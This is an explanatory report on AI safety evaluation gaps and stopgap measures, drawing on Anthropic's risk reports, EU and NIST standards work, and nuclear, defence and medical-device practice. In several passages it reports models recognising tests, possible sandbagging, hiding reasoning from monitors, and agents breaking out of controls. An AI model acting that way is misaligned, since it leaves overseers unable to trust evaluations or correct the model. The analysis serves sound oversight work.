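# Interim measures for known gaps in AI safety evaluation while the standards are being written

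## What an evaluation gap is, and where AI evaluation standards stand

AI safety evaluation means testing AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, mostly before release. The companies that build the most capable models tie decisions to the results in published frontier safety frameworks. Each framework sets out capability thresholds (levels of dangerous ability, for example at helping someone build a biological weapon) and the stronger safeguards the developer will apply once a model reaches one. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025. All of these frameworks need tests that show whether a model has reached a threshold. Some of those tests do not exist, others are no longer informative, and the organisations that might define an adequate test are still drafting their standards.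 Nuclear power, banking, aviation, medical devices and payment security have all gone through similar periods and have worked out rules for them.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy required it to decide whether the model could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher" at Anthropic, a threshold it calls AI R&D-4. To rule this out, Anthropic used benchmark tasks and fixed in advance the scores below which it would treat a model as clearly incapable. Opus 4.6 roughly reached those scores, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

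The tasks were short and the threshold concerns long, complex projects, so that result did not show that the model could replace a researcher. But Anthropic had to show that the model could not, and it could no longer use the benchmark to do so. It turned instead to staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees. None of the 16 believed that Opus 4.6 could fully automate an entry-level job with current or near-future scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps). Some thought it might already come close with powerful enough scaffolding, and on one test an experimental scaffold had more than doubled the result of the standard one. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, observed in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that both the capability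 finding and the risk finding built on it rested primarily on those 16 answers.

For a couple of years, developers had justified releasing models by arguing that they were too incapable to do harm, citing low benchmark scores as evidence. In January 2025, the researcher Buck Shlegeris predicted in Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* that such inability arguments would fail within a year. Thirteen months later, Anthropic was still making one, but based it on a survey instead of benchmark scores.

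### The terms

A safety requirement is something an organisation must show or do for safety. It can come from a law, a licence, a standard or the organisation's own published policy. Anthropic set its own requirement, so it can also rewrite it, and it did so the same month. A summary by hugobowne of the system card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, describes in *Section 2* a new version of the policy with less emphasis on yes-or-no thresholds and more on overall risk assessments.

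An evaluation gap is a safety question that the available tests cannot answer well enough for the decision that depends on it. The same tests can therefore be adequate for one decision but not for another. For example, METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. In spring 2026 it put Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reported that METR thought its tasks could still pick out a model far more capable than the rest, but that it had too few tasks of that length for precise comparisons.

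A compensatory measure is a temporary substitute that offsets the safety lost while a requirement is unmet. A standards transition is the period when a standards body or regulator is writing or phasing in a new standard and the old one, if there is one, still applies.

A compensatory measure lets a model go ahead while a requirement is still unmet, and partly makes up for the gap until it is repaired. It differs from four other responses to an unmet requirement. Anthropic would have repaired the gap if it had written longer and harder tasks until the benchmark could again separate capable from incapable models. A permanent exemption would have excused Anthropic from ever having to rule out AI R&D-4. An approved equivalent is a different method that someone with authority permanently accepts as showing the same thing, so the requirement is met. In a pause, Anthropic would have held the model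 back until it had a working test.

Anthropic did two things that might qualify. One was to promise, with its previous model, that it would write a sabotage risk report for every more capable model, to the standard that applies above the AI R&D-4 threshold. Anthropic said this was to avoid depending on "difficult and subjective assessments" of what a model can do. The promise fits the definition well because Anthropic does some of the work required above the threshold without having found that the model crossed it.

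The survey fits less well because it provides weaker evidence on the original question and is not clearly temporary. Anthropic wrote that it might build more long tasks, but also that evaluation might have to depend more on expert judgement. If the survey or something like it becomes permanent, Anthropic is in effect treating it as an equivalent, and no outside body has the authority to approve or reject it.

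So far, the judgement calls have continued. In July 2026, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) complained in *Claude Opus 5* that the autonomy tests were fully saturated and that nobody seemed to be fixing them. In November, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, he accepted Anthropic's reading of the biology results for its newest model but rejected its decision that the model fell short of a threshold for speeding up AI research. He cited a METR estimate that AI was making such research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to 3 times. That estimate concerned a somewhat different internal model, so it does not settle whether the newest model met the threshold. Still, such disagreement is roughly what one would expect when informed people judge similar evidence against a threshold without an agreed measurement.

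### Four kinds of gap

An evaluation gap can arise in at least four ways:

- No test exists for the ability in question, or none that covers the part of it that matters.
- The test is saturated: models score near the top, so it no longer separates a dangerous model from a merely good one.
- Elicitation, the effort that testers put into drawing out a model's full ability, is too weak, and a low score may reflect the testers' effort.
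- The model recognises the test (evaluation awareness), and what it does there may not be what it does elsewhere.

Tests can saturate quickly. Researchers released LAB-Bench, a test of practical biology skills, in July 2024. By September, according to Transformer's January 2025 article, an OpenAI model scored 75% on its questions about correcting laboratory instructions, compared with about 79% for human experts with internet access. METR's suite had the same problem at its upper end, where only five of its 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or longer, so the strongest models' results depended on a handful of successes or failures.

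The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, encountered the elicitation problem. To keep its time estimates for hacking tasks comparable across models, it capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments in which a model reads and writes. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that the institute itself considers this cap low and believes it understates what recent models can do. In other experiments, it allowed up to 100 million tokens. The cap is fine for comparing models, but it leaves a gap for anyone who wants to know the most an attacker could get out of one.

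Evaluation awareness is probably the hardest of the four to deal with. Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, voiced suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model that they were being tested, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. A model might also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. Unlike saturation, awareness may not show in the scores. Anthropic accepts that its ways of measuring awareness are imperfect and that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers think, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

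These kinds of gap can occur together. Opus 4.6 had saturated the short tasks, no benchmark could settle whether it could complete long projects, and it did far better on one task with a better scaffold, which suggests that the standard elicitation was weak. Correct diagnosis matters because the fixes differ. Harder tasks help with saturation but not with a model that detects that it is being tested.

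### Who is writing the standards

As of early December 2026, none of the main standards bodies has finished a document specifying what a developer must show before ruling out a dangerous capability. They have finished some related documents, and those they are still writing vary widely in legal force.

AI standards carry the most legal weight in the European Union. The EU's AI Act states obligations in general terms and leaves much of the technical detail to harmonised standards, which two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write at the European Commission's request. Once the EU has published such a standard in its Official Journal, a company that conforms to it has a presumption of conformity, meaning that the authorities assume the company complies with the part of the law the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise.

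In May 2023, the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated 21 October 2026). One standard, on quality management for AI providers, came out in October 2026, and the rest are still in development. On 27 November, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to ensure that the drafting is more open (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

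Lawmakers responded to the delay in May 2026 by adopting an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI. It postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026), companies would otherwise have faced obligations before the technical specifications were finished and the enforcement system was in place.

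The postponement does little for the problem that Opus 4.6 raised, because Opus 4.6 and its rivals are general-purpose AI models, which the Act covers in a separate chapter. That chapter has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", to evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. But no standard for this testing exists, and as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested one for the chapter.

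Until a harmonised standard appears, Article 55 lets a provider rely on a Code of Practice to demonstrate compliance. The Commission presents the code for general-purpose models as a practical tool comparable to such a standard, but European Parliament Research notes that only a harmonised standard brings the presumption of conformity. Even if a developer follows the Code faithfully, the Commission could still judge its tests inadequate, and the developer would have to defend them without that legal presumption.

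Within a single law, the EU has therefore handled one standards transition by delaying the requirement and another by keeping the requirement and supplying a stopgap. The second approach is much closer to a compensatory measure, but it is unfinished. Under the Code, external evaluators help to assess systemic risks, and the EU has not settled who counts as qualified and independent. The Commission's AI Office presented a scoring system for evaluators to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, dated 21 October, still describes the system as a proposal and notes that the Office's views might change as the field develops.

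In the United States, this work is the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The centre changed its name to CAISSI in the autumn of 2026, after an executive order told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". It publishes guidance on evaluation, which developers do not have to follow.

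NIST's first draft on benchmark testing, AI 800-2, dates from January 2026 and covers how to choose a benchmark, run it and report the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* acknowledges that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge" and that automated benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation objective. In February, NIST published AI 800-3, on statistics. *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* (Jamison, 2026) describes its central distinction, between a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions and its accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. The two can differ, and each needs its own calculation. A developer that wants to rule out a dangerous ability cares about the second figure, but even that figure, if measured on short tasks, does not establish what the model can do on long ones.

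Two other NIST projects bear on the problem less directly. Over the summer, the agency opened a voluntary programme that tests models on unseen data, to guard against their having encountered the questions in training. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance on Blind Test Data* reports that NIST warned against reading too much into the early results, because the first version has few datasets and tasks. In October, NIST and two security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for cases in which an AI agent breaks out of its controls during training or evaluation, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. These practices cover how to respond to such incidents and do not address the quality of the evaluation itself.

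The newest and most relevant draft is NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which covers how to evaluate the extra ability a person gains from using a model, known as uplift. NIST published this first version, numbered SP 2400-801, on 24 November 2026 and is taking comments until 22 February 2027, so a final text is unlikely before spring. Developers already run uplift trials for biological weapons risk, and they will keep choosing their own designs at least until then.

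The international documents do not go that far either. In July 2026 NAAIMES, a network of national AI safety institutes and similar bodies, issued a best-practice document on running evaluations, but it left out adversarial testing of safeguards, tests of AI agents, and the interpretation of results (NAAIMES, 2026). Anthropic got stuck on interpretation because it had the scores but no rule for what they proved. The global standards organisations ISO and IEC work on AI through a joint committee. Its best-known product, ISO/IEC 42001 from 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems but contains no pass mark for a dangerous-capability test.

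That leaves the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The signatories committed to four layers of control. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports. Trump called the accord morally binding, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that it creates no new regulatory requirement. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* adds that it has no penalties, supervising agency or detailed technical standards for what an auditor must test.

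The accord's deadlines were set on 3 December, when officials met the companies. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team and hire its external auditor. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for internal controls in place, and they will "aim" to have had a board committee review their compliance, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The order is a little odd, because the auditors are to be hired a month before the standards they might audit against are due. The companies also set those standards themselves, so an auditor could confirm that a developer follows its own procedure for ruling out a capability even when that procedure amounts to asking 16 members of staff.

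### What happens to an unmet requirement

A developer in Anthropic's position cannot wait for these documents without pausing, and regulated industries rarely wait either. These industries tend to handle an unmet requirement in the same steps. Someone records it and decides whether work may continue. If it may, the organisation chooses a substitute measure and has to show that the substitute is adequate. If a test still works but measures badly, the organisation can add a safety margin to allow for the error. If the test cannot rule out the danger, the organisation can apply precautionary safeguards, as though it had found the danger. Ending the interim period usually takes a deadline and someone outside the organisation to enforce it. When the new guidance arrives, someone has to decide which older findings to re-check. The finding that Opus 4.6 could not do a junior researcher's job would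 be an obvious candidate.

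## Recording a gap and deciding whether work may continue

When Anthropic found that its benchmarks could no longer rule out that a model had reached the AI R&D-4 capability threshold, it recorded the finding, decided for itself whether the model had reached the threshold, and released it. Regulated companies often make the first judgement themselves too. A nuclear plant's staff decide whether a damaged pump still counts as working, and a medical device maker rates its own security flaws. But their regulators decide in advance what the company should record, which answers it may give and, in the stricter cases, which answer requires it to stop.

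### Degraded equipment in a nuclear plant

An American nuclear plant's licence comes with technical specifications, which list the equipment that has to work while the reactor runs. They include limiting conditions for operation, the lowest levels of performance that safe operation requires. If a plant no longer meets one of these conditions, a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulation requires it to shut the reactor down or take any remedial action the specifications permit. For example, safety systems normally have at least two redundant sets of equipment, and the specifications typically let a plant run on one of them for a limited time.

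A great deal therefore depends on whether a damaged item still counts as working, or "operable". Inspectors review the plants' answers with the help of the NRC's *Operability Determinations* (2019), which the agency still referred them to in May 2026. Older accounts describe an "immediate" determination followed by a "prompt" one, but the NRC dropped both when it rewrote the chapter, as the NRC's *Change Notice 19-032* (2019) records. The procedure now runs roughly as follows:

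1. Somebody notices a problem, perhaps on a round of the plant, in a routine test or in a supplier's notice of a defect. They usually enter it in the plant's corrective action programme, its running record of things to fix.
2. A senior reactor operator considers whether the problem has a substantive effect on the item's safety function. If it does not, the plant can go on presuming that the item works.
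3. If it does, the plant loses that presumption and has to make a formal determination. Staff assume that the accident the item exists for actually happens, and ask whether there is "reasonable assurance" that the item would do its job. Engineers can prepare the answer from analysis, partial tests, experience or judgement, but the senior operator on shift has to approve it.
4. The operator declares the item operable or inoperable.
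5. If it is inoperable, the plant has to follow its technical specifications. If it is operable but degraded, the plant can keep running until it makes a permanent repair, and it may add compensatory measures in the meantime.

The NRC recognises no indeterminate state between operable and inoperable. To keep calling an item operable, plant staff need reasonable assurance, which means "a high degree of confidence" but not certainty. They cannot leave its status recorded as unknown, or repeat a failed test until the item passes without finding out why it failed.

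The written record has to let someone who knows the technical field understand the basis for the decision, so that others, such as an NRC inspector, can review it independently. In an NRC example, a bearing in an emergency diesel generator runs hot during a test, and the operator decides that the generator is presumably still fine. An inspector then finds a rising temperature trend that nobody had noticed, or a limit in the manufacturer's manual that is lower than the alarm setting.

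The NRC expects an inspector's challenge to rest on credible technical evidence that is new or different from what the plant considered, so a question alone would not change anything. Evidence like this would qualify. If the plant still disagreed, the inspector would take the matter to NRC management, so the plant's initial decision may not be final.

The rule about stopping has an exception. Sometimes a plant unexpectedly breaches its specifications for a short time, and shutting down would not improve safety or might strain a power grid in a storm. If there is no time to amend the licence, the plant has to ask the NRC not to enforce the requirement in order to keep running.

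Equipment outside the technical specifications gets a functionality assessment instead. The plant similarly checks whether the equipment can still do what the licensing documents require, but no limiting condition follows directly from the result. The guidance is now in the NRC's *Operability Determinations and Functionality Assessments* (2026), an inspection procedure in force since 1 July. Plants normally make these assessments through the corrective action programme and go into more depth where the safety stakes are higher. Equipment that fails the assessment may still put the plant in breach of another rule, such as the one on fire protection.

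Inspectors review a sample of determinations and assessments, at least 13 a year at a site with one reactor, and the NRC budgets 87 to 113 hours for the whole procedure. They check whether staff looked beyond the obvious symptoms of a problem and whether any compensatory measures are in place and working as intended. One such measure is a fire watch, a trained person who looks out for fire while a sprinkler is out of order.

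### Security failures that a defence contractor may defer

The US defence department, now called the Department of War, has a different way of limiting what a company can decide for itself. Its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) applies to contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified government information. Level 2 has 110 security requirements. An assessor marks each as met or not met and subtracts points for the failures from a maximum of 110.

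The eCFR's *CMMC Scoring Methodology*, in the government's online text of federal regulations, sets the deductions by the damage a failure could do. A contractor loses five points for a failure that could lead to significant exploitation of its network or theft of the protected information, three for one with a specific and confined effect, and one for a failure with a limited or indirect effect. With *a*, *b* and *c* as the numbers of failures worth five, three and one points:

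score = 110 − 5*a* − 3*b* − *c*

The regulation lists 42 requirements worth five points, 14 worth three and 51 worth one. For two more, on encryption and on multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login), a contractor loses three or five points depending on how badly it falls short. The last requirement, the security plan, has no points value because an assessor cannot complete the assessment without it. A contractor with a security plan and nothing else would therefore score −203.

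The eCFR sets three conditions under which a contractor that scores below 110 can still get a conditional status. The contractor must score at least 88, which is 80% of 110. Each requirement it fails must be worth one point, except that it may also defer encryption if it encrypts the information with a product that lacks the required federal validation. It must also meet six requirements that no contractor may defer: the security plan, connections to outside systems, control of what the company posts publicly, escorts for visitors, logs of physical access, and management of physical access.

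| What the contractor has failed | Score | Conditional status? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 22 one-point requirements, none on the barred list | 88 | Yes |
| 23 one-point requirements, none on the barred list | 87 | No |
| Validated encryption, plus 19 one-point requirements, none on the barred list | 88 | Yes |
| Multi-factor authentication, absent for everyone | 105 | No |
| Multi-factor authentication, present only for remote and privileged users | 107 | No |
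| Escorts for visitors | 109 | No |

A contractor with 22 failures can thus pass conditionally while a contractor with one serious failure cannot, even though the second scores 17 points higher. This makes sense if some failures are serious enough to disqualify a contractor on their own. An intruder who gets in because a company has no multi-factor authentication does not do less damage because the company met the other 109 requirements. The department uses the score to limit how many small failures a contractor can accumulate, and uses the other two conditions for failures too serious for a high score to offset.

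The contractor must write a plan of action and milestones that lists the requirements it failed. Listing a requirement does not count as fixing it, so it stays "not met". The conditional status expires unless a closeout assessment confirms within 180 days that the contractor has fixed the listed items. A senior official must also affirm that the contractor complies, once when it gets the conditional status and again after the closeout.

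The regulation is more lenient about two kinds of gap. An assessor can mark a requirement as met despite a "temporary deficiency" if the contractor is managing it properly in a separate operational plan, or despite an "enduring exception" if the contractor describes it, with any mitigations, in its security plan. Contractors have a reason to argue for either label because it saves them points.

The bigger problem is that suppliers assess themselves. The Department of War had planned to phase in outside audits from 10 November 2026, but on 13 July, in *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), it suspended that phase and kept only the self-assessments. Small suppliers had complained of long waits for auditors and costs in the hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to CNA's *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits*.

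The pause was still in effect in mid-November. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reported that a 3 September memo had told contracting officers to remove the outside assessments from their requirements. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that a task force has since outlined some short- and medium-term changes.

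For now, a contractor that needs only a self-assessment judges for itself which requirements it has met and confirms its own repairs within the 180 days. It must still follow the list of items it may not defer, but no outside auditor checks whether it does so honestly. The programme began only in November 2025, so there is no record yet of whether conditional status leads to repairs.

### Flaws in medical devices already in use

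The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, handles security flaws more by setting deadlines for repair than by stopping use. This is because a device may already be in thousands of hospitals when its manufacturer discovers a flaw, and switching it off could hurt patients more than the flaw would.

The manufacturer first rates how easily someone could exploit the flaw and how badly a patient could be hurt if they did. Cybernet summarises the outcome as either a controlled risk, where the chance that an exploit harms a patient is acceptably low, or an uncontrolled risk, where it is not. The risk would presumably be uncontrolled if anyone on a hospital's network could change the dose that an infusion pump delivers, and controlled if an intruder could only dim the pump's screen, and only by opening the case.

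According to CyberMed, a manufacturer has to respond to an uncontrolled risk within 30 days and send out a tested fix by day 60. Responding means telling customers about the flaw, giving them interim protections they can use and planning the repair. These deadlines do not apply to controlled risks.

All this comes from guidance, the FDA's *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016), so "has to" is a little strong. The FDA still publishes it, with a note that it predates the agency's current quality-management regulation and that manufacturers should check that regulation too. Part of the incentive to comply is that, according to CyberMed, the FDA may use its enforcement discretion in favour of manufacturers that actively participate in an organisation for sharing information about security threats.

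This split is hard to apply to AI. The manufacturer needs to estimate how exploitable the flaw is before it can place it on either side, and with an evaluation gap, the developer lacks that estimate. Anthropic could not have said whether the risk from Opus 4.6 was controlled, in this sense, without first answering the question its benchmarks had left open. The NRC's question, whether there is enough evidence for confidence, suits the case better because a lack of evidence counts as a "no".

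### What AI developers write down

AI developers do record gaps, sometimes frankly. According to the contents list Anthropic published, its February 2026 Risk Report had a section on the limitations of its safeguards and another on whether sandbagging could distort the assessment of what its models cannot do. A second Risk Report followed on 14 August. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of that second report, says it has 186 pages and covers February to July. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

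Anthropic left the risk from automated AI research at "low", but wrote of an unreleased model it called Model 2 that "we are less confident in this assessment than we were in prior risk reports". It was less confident because its most concrete task-based evaluations no longer registered increases in what its models could do, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). This is a good record of an evaluation gap because Anthropic identifies the tests that have stopped working and the conclusion that depended on them, and admits that the conclusion is now weaker.

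Anthropic had already written something similar about Claude Mythos Preview. It judged that the model could not yet replace its research scientists and engineers, but was less confident of this than for any earlier model. According to hugobowne's notes on the system card, the model beat the best human results on every task in Anthropic's suite for automated research.

Scores can still rise on a saturated test, and an older model occasionally beats a newer one. On a task about making a piece of code run faster, Mythos Preview achieved a speedup of 399 times, compared with 190 for Opus 4.6 and 252 for the older Opus 4.5. But once every result is above what the best humans manage, a higher score does not show how close the model is to doing a researcher's whole job.

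Anthropic has therefore reported falling confidence at least twice without changing the conclusion. It may have been right both times, but it is hard to find a level of confidence at which it would have to change something. A nuclear plant has such a level, because once it loses reasonable assurance it must declare the equipment inoperable and follow its specifications. In this respect Anthropic's ratings are more like functionality assessments, in which the company records an honest answer that doesn't trigger an automatic shutdown.

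The NRC also wants a record that an informed outsider can check. METR tried to check the February report in this way. METR says it saw five passages that the published version left out and a draft of an internal review, and got answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) concluded that the evidence in the report was not enough, and that on that evidence alone it would probably have disagreed that the catastrophic risk from automated research was "very low".

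METR did eventually agree with the conclusion, because other evidence had appeared since the release, including its own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key area of research. That is reasonable evidence about Opus 4.6, but the absence of public reports could not have supported the decision to release the model, because it could only be observed after the release.

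Anthropic can also record only the gaps it notices. According to rud.is, Anthropic disclosed in the August report that one of its classifiers, which screen conversations for dangerous content, had not covered everything it should have for eleven months, and it revised an earlier rating for chemical and biological risk as a result. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* appears to describe the same lapse. Anthropic had in effect presumed that the filter was working. Nuclear plants routinely presume the same of their equipment, but they also test it on a schedule, and a scheduled test of the filter might have caught the problem much sooner.

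For part of the August report, Anthropic gave a copy of its model Mythos 5 access to internal documents, code and Slack channels, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. In a review that took 24 minutes, the model noted that it had a conflict of interest, as a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models, and called the section candid and largely faithful. It also objected that one part was "more reassuring than the full record supports", because a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly and some evaluations had leaked into the training data.

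To its credit, Anthropic published these criticisms. The leaked evaluations are themselves an evaluation gap, since a model that has seen a test in training may do better on it or recognise it later. Still, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a Claude model is not an independent inspector, and Anthropic's trust, a body that oversees the company, did not ask for an outside review of this report. His opinion of the company nonetheless improved somewhat, largely because it disclosed so much that it did not have to.

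Evaluation awareness is now the gap with the most striking figures. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues said only that it had become more common for models to tell tests from real use, and that dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected before release. In December, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

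The 96% figure means that the institute had hardly any cases in which the model seemed not to suspect a test, and so little to compare the rest with. It does not mean that 96% of the results are wrong, because a model can consider that it might be in a test without behaving differently. A low figure would not have been very reassuring either, because a model could suspect a test without writing it down. The institute also found that recent models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that they can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to.

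### Whether any gap bars release

It is unclear whether any AI developer has a list of evaluation gaps that bar deployment, like the six requirements that a defence contractor may never defer. Frontier safety frameworks deal mainly with what a model can do, not with what the tests cannot show. Developers do sometimes hold a model back because of such a gap. In August, OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios. But that decision applied to one model, and a developer that decides case by case can decide differently next time.

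If a developer did write such a list, the defence department's weights suggest how to start. The department takes off five points for failures that could expose the whole network. The closest equivalent in AI is a gap that undermines many tests at once, such as evaluation awareness or leaked test questions. A shortage of very long tasks has a more limited effect, unless a release decision depends on those tasks, as it did with Opus 4.6. In that case, the developer's other tests would not help much even if they all worked.

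The main difficulty is that nobody yet knows how to build a test that a frontier model reliably fails to recognise, whereas a contractor knows how to escort visitors and can start tomorrow. If evaluation awareness were on the list, a figure like 96% might bar every new frontier model until the problem was solved.

The NRC would not see this as an objection. A plant that cannot repair a required pump must follow its specifications, even if nobody knows how to repair the pump and the plant has to shut down. AI developers are unlikely to accept such a rule for evaluation awareness unless a law requires it. They would have less excuse for refusing it when they can fix the gap themselves, as with an untested filter, a leaked benchmark or a test run with too little elicitation. For gaps that nobody can close yet, a developer that wants to go ahead needs a substitute and some way of showing that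 it is good enough.

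## Choosing a substitute measure and showing that it is adequate

American nuclear plants have had to find substitutes for broken fire protection since the late 1970s. Their regulator has described how plants should choose these substitutes and how some chose badly. The basic idea is that a substitute has to replace the particular protection the plant has lost, but more than one plant has instead used whatever was easiest to arrange.

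### Browns Ferry and the three layers

On 22 March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama used a candle to check for air leaks where cables passed through a wall, and set the sealing material alight. Until then, American nuclear plants had much the same fire protection as coal-fired power stations. The regulator generally accepted a plant's fire protection if it met local fire codes and satisfied the plant's insurer. The fire showed that plants ran the cables of their safety systems too close to those of the backups, so one fire could disable both.

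A review group appointed by the NRC recommended that plants set up temporary protection wherever they disable their normal fire protection. The agency issued guidelines in 1976, but some plants refused to adopt parts of them, and in 1980 it issued a binding rule. Every operating plant must now have a fire protection plan, and each plant sets out its compensatory measures in a programme that the NRC approves. The NRC's *Compensatory and Alternative Regulatory Measures for Nuclear Power Plant Fire Protection (CARMEN-FIRE)* (2015), which Brookhaven National Laboratory prepared as a reference for the agency's staff, describes this history and the resulting practice.

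The programmes have three layers:

1. Prevent fires from starting.
2. Quickly detect and put out the fires that do start.
3. Protect the equipment needed to shut the reactor down, so that a fire nobody puts out in time cannot prevent a safe shutdown.

No layer of protection is perfect, and a plant's operators can partly make up for a weakness in one layer by strengthening another. This is why a person watching for smoke can stand in for a broken sprinkler. But the substitution only works if the operators know which layer is weakened and by how much.

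### Hourly and continuous fire watches

For common faults, such as a blocked sprinkler head, a plant's programme already names a substitute measure. The NRC's original standard specifications, from about 1978, gave plants an hour after discovering a fault to put the measure in place. After 1986, plants moved most of these requirements from their licences' technical specifications into documents they control themselves. The NRC compared a sample of programmes with the old specifications and found that the measures had changed little.

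The most common measure is an hourly fire watch, in which a trained person visits the affected area every 60 minutes. A round may be up to 15 minutes late, but the plant must still complete 24 rounds in 24 hours. One person can often cover several areas within the hour.

A continuous fire watch stays in a single fire area, has no other duties that would require leaving it, and normally leaves only when someone takes over. One person can cover several rooms in the area if they are easy to reach and the person checks each one about every 15 minutes. The watch can't be shared between rooms this way while anyone is welding or grinding in the area.

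The choice between an hourly and a continuous fire watch depends mostly on whether the area has working automatic detectors. If it does, an hourly watch is usually enough, because a fire that starts between rounds will still set off an alarm. If it does not, somebody has to be there all the time.

An hourly fire patrol adds something even when the smoke detectors work. Unlike a detector, a person can notice flammable rubbish before it burns, and can tell the control room where a fire is, how big it is and what started it. In 2002, NRC inspectors found a plant that had decided patrols added very little and had changed its programme so that it could take sprinklers and fire barriers out of service without posting any watch. The inspectors objected that the plant had given no technical basis for this and had weakened one layer of protection without strengthening another.

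A plant can also choose a measure that its programme does not list. It usually needs no prior approval from the NRC, but it has to evaluate the measure and show that the measure would not harm the plant's ability to shut down safely. According to the NRC, the evaluation should consider what could burn in the area, what could ignite it, how well people and automatic systems could detect and fight a fire there, and, where relevant, how likely people are to make mistakes. The plant should also check for side effects, since closing a valve to stop a leak, for example, might reduce the flow of water to something else.

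In one of the NRC's hypothetical cases, workers spend six weeks running new cables through the wall of a room protected by a carbon dioxide system. The gas could suffocate them, and it would leak out through the new openings, so the plant locks the system out. Under its programme, the plant must then keep a continuous fire watch and provide extra firefighting equipment. The NRC considers these measures acceptable, though not as safe as a working gas system.

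But the workers are only there for eight hours a day. If they plug the openings each evening with fire-resistant pillows, which swell when heated, the plant can switch the gas back on and restore the protection it lost for the other 16 hours. It then needs the fire watch only while people are working.

### A cracked fire barrier, worked through

In another hypothetical case, the NRC shows how the listed measure can be the wrong one. A room contains equipment for one of a plant's two shutdown systems, train A. If a fire destroyed that equipment, the operators would rely on train B, but some of train B's cables run through the same room. The plant has wrapped those cables in a barrier that should withstand fire for three hours.

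Staff find several cracks right through the underside of the barrier, wide enough to see the cables through. The programme requires an hourly fire watch when a barrier is damaged but the room's detectors work.

The assessment starts with what the plant has left in each layer:

| Layer | What the plant has left | Condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preventing fires | Normal controls on flammable materials and sources of ignition | Normal |
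| Detecting and fighting fires | Working smoke detectors, sprinklers that do not reach these cables, and a fire brigade | Limited |
| Protecting the shutdown equipment | A cracked barrier, and no procedure or training for operators if the cables fail | Highly degraded |

This room is a bad place for a crack because the cables run directly above electrical cabinets that could catch fire and have vents in the top. The cable insulation does not meet the standard flame test. A short circuit between two wires in one cable would close a valve, cutting off a pump's water supply and wrecking the pump.

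The NRC estimates that a fire in the cabinets would damage the cable in five to eight minutes. The fire brigade takes ten minutes on average to arrive.

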